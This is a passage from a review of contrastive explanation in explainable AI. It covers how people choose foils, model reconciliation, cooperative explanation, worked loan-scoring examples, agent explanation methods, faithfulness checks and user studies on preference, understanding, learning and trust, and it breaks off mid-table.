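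In one scene, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The possible foils are that Frank opens it, that Sally leaves it shut, and that she turns on the air conditioning. Versions of the scene differ in who wants cooler air, whether it is hotter inside or outside, and whether the window or the air conditioning works better.

Each participant joined one of four groups of about 50. One group chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind, assuming the questioner knew as much about the scene as they did. The other three groups chose among the same options in answer to different questions. Besch and Gerstenberg compared the percentage of people in each group who chose each of the 45 options (three per vignette).

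| Group | Question | Correlation with the foils people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Foil selection | "What did the questioner mean?" | |
| Prior expectation | "What do you think could happen next?" | .58 |
| Closeness | "What do you think is closest to what happened?" | .62 |
| Hindsight expectation | "What do you think could have happened instead?" | .82 |

Hindsight accounted for 67% of the variation in people's choice of foil, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for prior expectation. Combining all three in one statistical model raised the share only to 72%, and only hindsight still had a clear positive effect. In a second analysis, hindsight predicted individual choices much better than treating the three options as equally likely, closeness did somewhat better, and prior expectation did worse.

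Hindsight and prior expectation can lead to different foils because the event itself is evidence. In one version of Besch and Gerstenberg's window scene, only Frank wants cooler air, it is hotter outside than inside, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Beforehand, Frank seems most likely to act, and the air conditioning seems the obvious thing to use. Once readers learn that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour. Her decision to act is then less puzzling than her choice of the window, so the most likely foil is that she used the air conditioning.

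The same thing could happen with a loan. Suppose the bank had offered the applicant €6,000, although the most likely outcome for someone with her debts was a refusal. If she asks "why €6,000?", the natural foil is the full €10,000 rather than a refusal, because the offer shows that the bank is willing to lend. An assistant that looked up the most common outcome for similar applicants would wrongly choose refusal as the foil.

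Some of the high correlation may come from phrasing, because the hindsight question ("what could have happened instead?") resembles the foil options, which all contained "instead of" or "instead". The study also had no real questioner, so participants could agree on which foil to attribute to someone and still be wrong about what a particular person meant. They chose from three ready-made foils, and all the scenes concerned people's actions. Participants also assumed that the questioner knew everything they knew, whereas users of an AI system rarely know as much about the case as the system does.

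### Language models on the same task

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes to four large language models. Each model answered every question 50 times and could reply only with the letter of an option. The table shows how often each model's most common choice of foil matched the most common human choice, and the share of the variation in its choices explained by its own hindsight judgements.

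| | Matches with people (of 15) | Variation accounted for by hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 3% |

Picking at random would produce about five matches, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. The two larger models usually matched the most common human answer, but their choice of foil was only loosely related to their answers about what could have happened instead.

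The models were also poor at reflecting disagreement among people. Besch and Gerstenberg compared each model's spread of answers with the human spread using cross-entropy, where a lower score is better. Predicting one half of the participants' answers from the other half's scored 0.86, while the models scored between 1.65 and 2.63. Giving each option a third of the answers would score 1.10, better than any of the models. The score rises sharply when a model almost never gives an answer that many people choose. A designer might therefore use a model's most common foil as a guess, but shouldn't treat 50 identical answers as a sign that users agree.

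Stronger models have since appeared, and these four had to answer without reasoning first, so the results do not show what a current assistant can do. Besch and Gerstenberg advise that chatbot users may need to state the foil explicitly.

### Correcting the user's mental model

The applicant's foil comes from her beliefs about her finances and the bank's rules. Those beliefs led her to expect approval, but at least one of them differs from what the system used. Two formal accounts treat an explanation as a correction to such beliefs, so the assistant might not have to identify a single foil.

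One account comes from research on planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the observation that a robot's plan may be the best one given what the robot knows, but look wasteful to a person who knows something different. To explain the plan, the robot tells the person enough to make it come out best in their model too:

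Cost of the plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model

They call an explanation complete if it meets this condition, and minimally complete if no smaller set of corrections meets it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses essentially the same definition of an explanation.

Their example is a robot that has to carry a block across a room. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who thinks the robot can simply move would see the tucking as a wasted step. But the robot must have its arm tucked in and its torso lowered before it moves, or it may topple over, and tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The person is missing all three facts, but only needs to be told that moving requires a tucked arm. They can then see that no shorter plan would work.

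A minimal correction can stop explaining the plan once the person learns more. If they find out that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will puzzle them again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the person learns. In this case it has two corrections: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking in the arm lowers it.

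This approach needs no particular foil because the plan has to beat every alternative. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the idea as independent of how a system represents its model, so it should carry over to a loan decision. Suppose again that the bank still counts €50 a month for a loan the applicant has repaid, so she puts her debt payments at 38% of her income and the bank puts them at 40%. Suppose also that she thinks the limit is 45%, when it is 35%. Changing her debt figure to the bank's 40% would not explain the refusal, since 40% is still below 45%. The smallest correction that would explain it is "the limit is 35%", because her own figure of 38% is above that.

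But this leaves out the €50, the one thing she could dispute. The method only moves the user's model towards the system's, so it works best when the system is right. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person might negotiate and get the robot to change its model instead, but their algorithms don't cover this. If she wants to contest the decision, an assistant that gives her the smallest correction could hide the bank's mistake.

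Their method also assumes the system knows what the user believes. Even then, the search for the smallest correction can be slow. In one test problem, it took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a second paper with the same main title, tested the idea on people. Twenty-two students explained a rescue robot's routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Those who could say as much as they liked mostly passed on every difference between the maps, while those who had to be brief mostly found the smallest sufficient set. In another study, 27 people judged whether routes were the best available, and those who asked for an explanation were usually right. About a third of the time, though, people asked for one even when the route was already the best on their own map. They lost points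 for wrong judgements, so they may have wanted to check. A request for an explanation therefore doesn't always mean the user expected something else.

Some students compared the route with particular alternatives, and Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that explanations could be shorter if the system could estimate which plans the user expects. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead lets users state the contrast themselves, as an extra constraint on the plan. For example, "Why tuck in the arm?" would become a request for a plan in which the arm stays out.

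### Explanation as cooperation

The other account drops the assumption that the explainer knows the user's beliefs. *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an explainer, Alice, who infers what Bob believes from his asking "why?" and then decides what to tell him.

Alice considers each set of beliefs that Bob might have. For each one, she estimates how likely he would have been to say nothing about earlier events and to ask about this one, and weights this by how common such beliefs are, so his silence counts as evidence. Suppose the loan applicant is wrong about either the limit or her debts, with equal probability. Before the decision, the bank showed her a list of the debts it had counted, and she did not query it. If half of the applicants who are wrong about their debts would have queried the list, and only 5% of the others, the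 chance that she is wrong about the limit rises from 50% to 66% (0.95 ÷ 1.45). If half of all applicants skip the list, the chance rises to only 57%. Such inattention is likely, given how many people in the student drop-out experiment missed an instruction hidden in an explanation.

Alice then chooses what to say. A statement is valuable if it makes what Bob has just seen, and what he is about to see, less surprising:

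Value = p(now) + γ × p(next event) + γ² × p(the event after that) + …

Here p is the probability Bob would give to each event after hearing the statement, and γ (at least 0 and below 1) is how much Alice cares about sparing him later confusion. She subtracts from this value a penalty for length and another for telling Bob things he already knows, which can come across as condescending. The more a statement's value exceeds its penalties, the more likely she is to choose it.

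To test the account, Chandra and colleagues asked 100 people to choose Alice's lines by ticking boxes. Alice is taking Bob to a shop by an unexpected route, and up to four things may be unusual: a street is closed, she needs cash, a shop is shut, or the bank's staff are on strike. Across 15 scenarios, the full account explained 88% of the variation in which statements people included. The researchers then refitted the account with one part removed at a time.

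| Version of the account | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full account | 88% |
| Alice assumes that Bob thinks nothing is unusual | 86% |
| Alice ignores Bob's later confusion | 81% |
| Alice pays no extra cost for telling Bob what he knows | 51% |

Inferring Bob's beliefs is the hardest part to build, but it mattered least overall. An explainer that always assumed Bob expected an ordinary day did almost as well, although the inference helped in particular scenarios. Leaving out what Bob already knew mattered most. This is encouraging for designers, because an assistant that uses a sensible default and gives short answers may come close to what people do. But Chandra and colleagues fitted each version to the same answers it had to explain, and they measured what people would say to Bob, not whether Bob would understand it. A default is also much easier to choose in a town with four possible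 surprises than in a bank.

The same group built a tool that explains puzzling results in the programming language JavaScript. It searches for a common misconception that would have led the user to expect a different result, then corrects that misconception. This is easier in a field where the usual mistakes are well known.

### Choosing a foil in practice

A designer can choose a foil in five main ways. Suppose that of every 100 refused applicants who ask why, 70 are comparing the refusal with an approval, 20 with an earlier loan and 10 with another person's loan. These figures are invented, but a bank could get real ones by asking a sample of applicants.

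**Asking the user** is the most reliable method. The assistant can reply, "Were you expecting approval, or are you comparing this with an earlier loan or someone else's?" Miller points out that a user who names a foil also shows which part of the decision she doesn't understand. But all 100 applicants have to answer an extra question, although a default answer would have suited 70 of them. Asking is also impractical in a letter, and some people will pick a listed option they hadn't been thinking of.

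**The assistant can infer the alternative from the wording of the question.** It looks for a named alternative, a time ("this year"), another person ("my colleague") or an appeal to fairness ("I've never missed a payment"). This requires no extra effort from the user, but many questions contain no such clue. Besch and Gerstenberg note that speakers can also signal the contrast by stressing a word. "Why did you refuse *me*?" suggests a comparison with someone else, but people usually don't mark the stress when they type.

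The designer can **predict what most people in the user's position would have expected** and use that as the foil. Zana Buçinca and colleagues have built explanations this way. In the loan case, the predicted foil would be approval, which is right for 70 applicants and wrong for 30. The method requires data on people's expectations, and it fails most often for people whose situation is unusual.

Many systems score every possible outcome, so the assistant can use **the system's second choice** as the foil without knowing anything about the user. If the only outcomes are approval and rejection, the second choice for a rejected applicant is always approval, the same as the typical answer. With more outcomes, it might be an offer of €6,000 when the applicant expected €10,000, because the scores reflect what the system nearly did, which may have little to do with what the user expected. The second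 choice is also always an outcome for this application, so it can't represent last year's loan or a colleague's.

**The assistant can cover every plausible foil** by answering all three questions at once. Everyone gets the answer they need but also has to read two that they don't, and Chandra and colleagues' results suggest that people avoid such unneeded information when they explain things themselves. Miller cites Lipton's argument that explaining an outcome against every alternative amounts to listing all its causes. Sometimes, though, one sentence can address two foils: "Your debt payments have risen from 30% to 40% of your income since last year, and the limit is 35%." That would answer the questions of 90 of the 100 applicants.

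These methods work better in combination. The assistant can use any clue in the user's wording and otherwise assume the typical foil. If it also states that assumption, a user who had a different foil in mind can correct it in one message, and other users don't need to reply. For an applicant who gives no clue, the reply might be: "I take it you were expecting approval. The system refused because your debt payments take 40% of your income, and the limit for this loan is 35%. If you're comparing this with an earlier loan or someone else's, tell me and I'll explain the difference as far as I can."

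## Building a contrastive explanation

Once the assistant has a foil, it has to work out what separates the foil from the fact. A person could do this by hand in five steps:

1. State the fact and the foil.
2. List the reasons for each.
3. Remove the reasons they share.
4. Check that the remaining reasons account for the difference in outcome.
5. Put those reasons into words.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but it is needed because a real difference can be too small to change the outcome. The steps are easiest to follow with a system that adds up points.

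### A refusal worked by hand

The applicant in the earlier examples has never missed a payment, so this example uses another invented applicant, a man at a different bank. His bank's system starts everyone at 500 points, adds or subtracts points for each part of the file, and approves anyone who reaches 550. It approved him last year but refused him this year, and he asks why he didn't get the loan this time.

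| | This year (fact) | Last year (foil) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Income | +60 | +60 | 0 |
| Time at his address | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Debts | −40 | −5 | −35 |
| Missed payment | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| Total | 510 | 575 | −65 |
| Result | Refused | Approved | |

The explanation leaves out his income and address because they earned the same points in both years. It includes the debts and the missed payment, which together account for the whole 65-point fall and take him from above the pass mark to below it.

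The check also shows that either change alone would have led to a refusal, since the extra debts would have left him with 540 points and the missed payment with 545. If the assistant blamed only the larger item, he might bring his debts back to last year's level, apply again with 545 points and get a second refusal. A better answer would be: "You scored 575 last year and 510 this year, and you need 550. Your higher debts cost you 35 points and the missed payment cost you 30. Either would have been enough for a refusal, so undoing just one of them won't get you the loan."

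A different foil changes the answer. Suppose his sister has the same debts, has also missed a payment and has lived at her address just as long, but gets 100 points for her income. She scores 500 + 100 + 20 − 40 − 30 = 550, and the system approves her. If he asks why it refused him and not her, the answer is that he got 40 fewer points for his income.

### What counts as a difference

The third step is based on Lipton's Difference Condition, which *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) quotes. An explanation of why P happened instead of Q has to "cite a causal difference between P and not-Q", where not-Q is the fact that the foil, Q, didn't happen. The difference consists of something that helped to cause P and "the absence of a corresponding event" from whatever led up to not-Q.

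The word "corresponding" matters because a cause present in both cases can't explain the difference between them. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford didn't also invite him. His wish to see friends doesn't explain it, because he had good friends at both.

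Lewis proposed a looser test, under which an explanation cites a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lipton shows that this test accepts too many explanations. If both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass, because it could not have caused him to go to Oxford. By the same test, the man's missed payment would explain why the system refused him and not his sister, even though she missed one too. The table avoids this mistake by comparing his missed payment with hers.

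A missed payment raises another problem, because it is something that did not happen. As Lipton words it, the explanation must cite an event that is present in the history of the fact and absent from that of the foil, but here the payment is absent from the history of the fact and present in that of the foil. Lavelle and colleagues argue that absences can explain outcomes, but that the contrastive model needs a significant adjustment to allow for them. It is hard to say which absences count. Milk may go off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge, but nobody would say that it went off because the Queen didn't put it back. Similarly, the man's employer didn't pay his bill either, but nobody would cite that as an explanation.

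Miller later restated the condition in terms of structural causal models, which describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations that determine the value of each from the values of others. In his version, the answer to a contrastive question is a pair: the actual values of some variables and a second set of values for the same variables. The pair has to meet four conditions:

1. The actual values are at least part of a cause of the fact.
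2. The second values are at least part of a cause of the foil, either in another case that really happened or in a hypothetical variant of this one.
3. Each variable has a different value in the two sets.
4. No further variable could join the pair without breaking one of the first three conditions.

This version fits the loan example better. "Missed a payment" and "missed none" are two values of one variable, so an absence needs no special treatment. The words "part of a cause" also fit, because undoing one change alone would not reverse the refusal.

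Both versions are hard to apply when the man asks why the system refused him rather than approving him, and has no earlier loan or other person in mind. Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature changed differently. Miller's version allows a hypothetical case but doesn't specify which one. The man would reach 550 if he had no debts, and also if his income earned another 40 points, so "your debts" and "your income" are both defensible answers. The designer has to choose a comparison, such as the average approved applicant or the nearest approved file that the man could realistically achieve, and should state that choice in the explanation.

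### Filtering an agent's reasons

Some systems choose actions instead of adding up points, and their reasons are harder to compare side by side. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) automates the removal of shared reasons in one family of such systems, belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs with goals and several plans for reaching them. The goals, plans and actions form a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice. An explanation can draw on three kinds of reason: the goals that an action served, the conditions that made it possible or ruled out alternatives, and the agent's preferences among the available options.

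In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee in three ways. The kitchen's coffee is free but poor, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. A colleague called Ann has a better machine, but the agent can use it only if she is in her office. The shop's coffee is good but expensive. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. There are six reasons why it fetched its own card, but only two of them explain why it did so instead of fetching a colleague's.

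| Reason | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|
| The goal was to get kitchen coffee | No |
| A staff card was available | No |
| Ann was not in her office | No |
| The agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No |
| The agent's own card was available | Yes |
| The agent prefers its own card to a colleague's | Yes |

The first four reasons explain why the agent was heading for the kitchen, where either card would have worked. The method removes them by finding the choice at which the fact and the foil diverge, and dropping the goals, conditions and preferences that belong to earlier choices. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the user would have asked about those if they had been surprising.

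If the user names no foil, the method first collects every valid one. A valid foil is an action the agent didn't take but could have taken as the first step down another branch from the same choice. The method then keeps each reason that is relevant to at least one of these foils. This avoids leaving out a relevant reason, but it can make the explanation as long as it would be without a foil. In the coffee example, going straight to the shop is also a valid foil. All six reasons help to explain why the agent didn't do that, so by these rules the explanation includes all six if the user names no foil.

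To test more widely how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each. For every action in a tree, he counted the reasons in the full explanation and in the contrastive one for each valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than 10 reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same however long the full one became. Contrastive explanations therefore leave out more reasons as the agent gets more complex, and few when the full explanation is already short. They were also substantially shorter than full explanations for two ready-made trees, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics. All these counts are for a known foil, and they measure how much a user has to read, not how much the user understands.

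Another method explains a decision by what would have happened otherwise. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies it to a program that schedules hospital nurses and incurs penalties for breaking rules. The penalty for an understaffed shift is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, and the penalty for splitting a nurse's days off is 3. When a user asks about an assignment, the explanation program checks which rules the scheduler would have broken by deciding otherwise. An answer might be, "Howard works on Friday night because the shift would otherwise have had two nurses instead of three." If the alternative breaks no rule, the answer should be that another schedule would have been just as good.

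### Comparing the system's answer with a likely human one

Winikoff's method can list foils but cannot predict which one a user is likely to have in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) build this prediction into the explanation in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system advises people choosing the best of seven exercises for a fictional character, and it has four parts.

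**The task model** supplies the fact. It scores each exercise by how well its intensity, benefits and setting suit the character, using weights learned from a kinesiology expert's choices. To control the number of mistakes in the experiment, the researchers replaced some of the model's suggestions with wrong ones.

**The human model** scores the same features, but with weights learned from 100 choices by 20 people without specialist training. The foil is the exercise this model scores highest, excluding the system's suggestion.

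**The contrast module** compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights:

Difference on a feature = weight × (fit of the suggestion − fit of the foil)

A positive result favours the system's suggestion, a negative one favours the foil, and features with a result of zero are left out. The loan table uses the same subtraction.

**The presentation module** is GPT-4, a large language model that turns the result into prose. It receives the character's description, both exercises and the features on which each is better. It also adds everyday knowledge missing from the scores, such as that cardio helps people lose weight.

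One character, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system suggests pilates, but the predicted human choice is resistance training. The explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out intensity and setting, which the ordinary one-sided explanation includes. Acknowledging the foil's advantage first also addresses Lipton's open question of how to handle several differences that work against each other. For example, if the refused man's income had risen since last year, an answer could begin with the points he had gained.

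The human model's predictions are rough. Given two exercises, it picked the one a layperson had preferred 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People disagreed with one another, so a single model of the average person was bound to miss many individual choices. Still, a system that used the task model's second choice as the foil would often have addressed a different alternative, because the predicted foil matched that choice for only 63% of 1,000 generated characters.

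Most earlier methods take the foil from the model, as Buçinca and colleagues point out. A foil tree is a small decision tree that approximates the system's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. The method finds the branch that leads to the fact and the nearest branch that leads to the foil, then explains the result by the conditions on which they differ. Pertinent negatives are features whose absence matters to the result. For example, a patient with a cough and fever may be diagnosed with flu rather than pneumonia partly because they have no chills, which a list of their symptoms would leave out.

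### How a contrast goes wrong

A foil can be an outcome that the system is unable to produce. Suppose the refused man asks why the system didn't offer him the loan at a higher interest rate, but the system can only approve or refuse. No file would have produced that offer, so the foil's column in the table is empty. The designer can detect this by checking the list of possible outputs, or by changing the inputs and finding that the foil never appears. Winikoff's test for valid foils screens out such alternatives before the comparison starts. Without such a test, a language model could easily produce a false reason, such as "your missed payment made a higher rate too risky". The explanation should say that the system cannot set rates and name someone who can.

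Subtraction cannot divide the points between causes that interact. It works in the loan table because each item is worth the same number of points whatever else is in the file. Suppose instead that the higher debts alone would lower the score by 10 points, the missed payment alone would also lower it by 10, and the two together would lower it by 65. The man would have scored 565 with only one of these and got his loan, but he scores 510 with both. Counting the debts first attributes 10 points to them and 55 to the missed payment, while counting the missed payment first gives the reverse. The sign of an interaction is that the separate effects (10 + 10) do not add up to the total (65). Neither cause then has a true figure of its own, so the explanation should present them as a combination: "The system refused you because you missed a payment while your debts were high."

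In other cases, the method works as designed but removes a shared factor that the user needed. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula when one side is ready. The full explanation includes the fact that the side was ready. The contrastive one has tossing the pancake as its foil, so it is only "I did this because I have a spatula". Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that they hadn't thought of tossing as a likely alternative. Similarly, in a scenario where a drone flies towards a charging station, the contrastive explanation is that it did this instead of charging because it wasn't at the station, which omits the low battery.

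The answer about the man's sister has the same weakness. His lower income explains why the system refused him and not her, but he could conclude that his debts don't matter. To catch this, a designer can remove each shared factor separately and see whether the fact changes. Without his debts, the man would have scored 550 and got the loan, but without the missed payment he would have scored only 540 and still been refused. The explanation should therefore mention the debts even though his sister has them too: "Your sister's debts are as high as yours, but her income makes up for them."

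The hardest failure to spot is a fluent contrast that does not reflect how the system decided, because the text itself shows no sign of the error. Buçinca and colleagues reduced this risk by having other parts of their system choose the exercises and the features to compare, leaving only the wording and some general knowledge to the language model. Buçinca then checked every explanation in the experiment by hand and found only occasional mix-ups of characters' indoor and outdoor preferences. She and her colleagues acknowledge that nobody could check explanations this way at scale, and propose that other AI agents review them. The one-sided explanations had a weaker safeguard, because the language model received the suggested exercise and a general list of what the expert considers, but not the features that produced the exercise's score.

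An explanation can state accurate facts about exercise and still be unfaithful to how the system chose its suggestion. In 4 of the 14 tasks with AI support, the researchers made the system err by replacing the expert-based suggestion with the human model's top choice. According to their description, the contrast module still used the expert's weights. The explanation for a wrong suggestion would therefore have given true facts about the two exercises, but the system would not have used those facts to choose between them.

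The foil can be unfaithful too. The interface introduced it with the words "many people would choose", but when the human model and the expert model had the same first choice, the system used the human model's second choice as the foil. In a check on 50 new characters, the two models agreed on 60% of them, so this case is common. For those characters, the system would have said that "many people would choose" an exercise that the human model ranked below the recommended one.

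Designers can test whether an explanation is faithful by running the system again. If the explanation attributes the rejection to the man's debts and missed payment, restoring both to last year's values should lead to approval, as it does here with 575 points. A program can also check that every number and reason in the text appears in the comparison table. Neither test covers claims about motives or causes in the world, such as "people who miss payments are careless with money", because nothing in the score corresponds to them. When the comparison is as simple as this loan's, a fixed sentence with blanks for the numbers prevents such claims because the language model can't add anything.

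## What contrastive explanations do to belief and trust

A contrastive explanation can be faithful to the system and still do nothing for the person who reads it. The usual argument that it will help is short: people explain things by contrast, so contrastive explanations serve them better. Spelled out, the argument has four steps, and any of them could fail:

1. People who ask why have an alternative in mind, even if they don't say so.
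2. They therefore prefer explanations that address an alternative.
3. Such explanations concentrate on what people don't know, so people understand the system better and learn more from it.
4. People who understand a system better trust it more, and rely on it when they should.

The first step comes from Miller's survey of how people explain things to one another. Buçinca et al. and Winikoff start from it without testing it. Their experiments and several others test the remaining steps, with weaker results for the later ones.

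### Preference

The largest test of preference gives little support to the second step. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) analysed answers from 698 people in the United States. Each read one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, good or bad news from a medical system, or a good or bad film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations of the decision. A "complete" explanation listed all the causes. Three contrastive explanations compared the person's case respectively with a hypothetical change (a counterfactual), someone who had the opposite outcome, and the person's own earlier situation. The other two described a similar person with the same outcome, one briefly and one in detail.

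Across the scenarios, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness and overall preference. They found its important points harder to pick out than those in most of the shorter explanations, but thought it helped them understand the decision best.

For the refused loan, however, the counterfactual and the contrast with another applicant were the most popular explanations. The contrasts with an earlier journey for the late arrival, and with a healthier patient for the bad medical news, also did about as well as the complete explanation. The paper's discussion contradicts these results by describing contrast as less effective for urgent decisions and for those with a winner and a loser.

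Participants' comments suggest that the content of an explanation mattered as well as its form. In the loan scenario, 17 people mentioned employment as decisive and 17 mentioned income, often because they already believed that these matter. The applicant was a 67-year-old retiree, and the popular counterfactual was that she could have had the loan if she had been employed with a higher income. This matched what participants believed about lending, but she could hardly act on it. Participants also disagreed about comparisons with other people. Of the 77 who commented on them, 17 liked being compared with similar people, 14 disliked being compared with others, and 13 wanted no comparison.

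Winikoff found a similar split. His participants read three scenarios about an imaginary pancake-making robot and three about an imaginary search-and-rescue drone. At the end of the survey, they compared a full explanation, which gave all the machine's reasons, with a contrastive one. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, including the pancake flip with its unlikely foil. They had no clear preference in the remaining two.

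In both studies, people saw the explanations side by side, so someone who had just read a complete account knew what the shorter ones left out. A refused applicant normally gets only one explanation. The rankings show which explanations people prefer when they can compare several, but they may not predict how satisfied people are with the one they get.

### Understanding

Early experiments gave mixed support to the idea that contrast improves understanding. *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2009 experiment by Brian Lim and his co-authors. Rules helped people understand how a system behaved, but rules explaining why it did something helped more than rules explaining why it didn't do something else.

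In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020), 100 people recruited online rated seven ways of explaining a robot's route across a map. They said they understood a move better when the robot gave a reason for it, such as that it led to the shortest route, than when it only stated the move. None of the explanations named a route the robot had rejected, so the benefit came from giving a reason, not from contrast as this report uses the term. The version with all the features the researchers called "contrastive" did not improve understanding as they had predicted, although people finished it faster than a description of every move.

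Van der Waa and colleagues tested what people had understood rather than relying on ratings alone. In their first experiment, 45 people imagined having diabetes and using a system that advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw contrastive rules, which stated the threshold at which the advice would change. A second saw contrastive examples, which paired a similar past situation where the same advice had been right with one where different advice had been right. A third saw no explanation. After 18 practice cases, everyone predicted the advice in 30 new situations and picked the factor they thought would decide it.

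The group with rules was much better than the other two at picking the decisive factor, but neither kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice. In the loan case, an applicant might similarly know that her debts were decisive but be unable to say whether the system would lend her €8,000. People with rules also felt more strongly that they understood the system than people without an explanation did. Across all participants, though, this feeling was uncorrelated with how well they predicted the advice (−0.01) and only weakly correlated with how well they picked the factor (0.19, which could easily be chance).

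More recently, researchers have tested whether the form of the counterfactual makes a difference. A point counterfactual gives one set of values that would have changed the result, such as "if your debt payments were €840 a month". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as "if they were anywhere from €0 to €840". Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two on house prices. They divided 236 people into four groups, who saw either point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, scores for the importance of each feature, or no explanation. The counterfactuals described what would have made the AI's estimate €50,000 lower.

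Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses with the AI's estimate and any explanation in view. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The improvement was small, at 0.16 of a standard deviation on a transformed scale, compared with 0.12 for point counterfactuals and 0.10 for importance scores. Röber and colleagues report no significant differences among the three kinds of explanation, yet conclude that interval explanations are clearly superior. The effect of intervals just reached significance and that of point counterfactuals just missed it, so these results are a poor basis for choosing between the two designs.

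It is also doubtful that this task measured understanding. A participant who moved closer to the AI's estimate would probably have made smaller errors without understanding the AI at all. The next 20 houses provided a better test, because participants had to predict the AI's estimate from the house's details alone. None of the explanations helped significantly.

The same pattern appears in the earlier studies of point counterfactuals that Röber and colleagues review. People consistently say that such explanations are useful, but objective tests of their understanding do not support this. Winikoff measured only perceived understanding, and contrastive explanations scored significantly higher than full ones in just one of his six scenarios (p = 0.04), a result that would not be significant after correcting for six tests. He also cites an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars,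 in which people given contrastive explanations understood the car no better than those given ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That could help someone who wants to contest a decision.

### Learning

The best result for contrastive explanations is in what people can do afterward without the system. Buçinca and colleagues tested their exercise adviser with 628 adults in the United States. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The researchers measured learning by each person's performance on the last five tasks, adjusted for their performance on the first five.

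| Condition during the 14 tasks | Correct during those tasks | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Suggestion with one-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a likely human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a random exercise | not given separately | 41% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the participant's own first choice | 57% | 43% |

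People who had seen a contrast with a likely human choice did significantly better when they later worked without the AI than people who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 questions on a five-question test, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from very small to medium. They were not significantly less accurate while the AI was helping. The one-sided explanations also contained facts about exercise, but their readers did not do significantly better afterwards than people who had worked without AI.

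The comparisons with the group without AI need extra care. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but by their description they did this only in the conditions with AI support, which may have made those conditions look slightly better. The comparison between contrastive and one-sided explanations doesn't have this problem, since the same rule applied to both.

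This experiment also comes closest to testing the first step of the argument. If people learn from a contrast because it addresses the alternative they have in mind, a contrast with a likely human choice should work better than a contrast with a random one. It did, by 6 points, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise usually suited the character in some respect, which would have narrowed the gap.

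The group whose own choice served as the foil scored 43%, not significantly different from the 47% for a predicted foil or the 39% for one-sided explanations. By the same reasoning, this group should have done best, because its foil was the actual one. The comparison is imperfect because people in this group received the advice only after they had decided, and those who already agreed with the AI got a one-sided explanation. They also felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil. An assistant that makes users commit to a choice before it explains may therefore annoy them without teaching them any more.

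The benefit varied with actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing evidence against one's own views. Among people who saw a predicted foil, those who scored high on a test of this habit got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for low scorers. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. Everyone took the final test in the same session, so the gain may not last.

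### Trust and belief

Winikoff's experiment offers the clearest evidence that contrast raises stated trust. He divided his participants into three groups, which saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and analysed answers from 104 people, about 35 in each group. After three scenarios with each machine, they filled in a trust scale from 1 to 5. The median scores were:

| | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
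|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 3.0 | 3.17 |
| Contrastive explanation | 3.5 | 3.67 |

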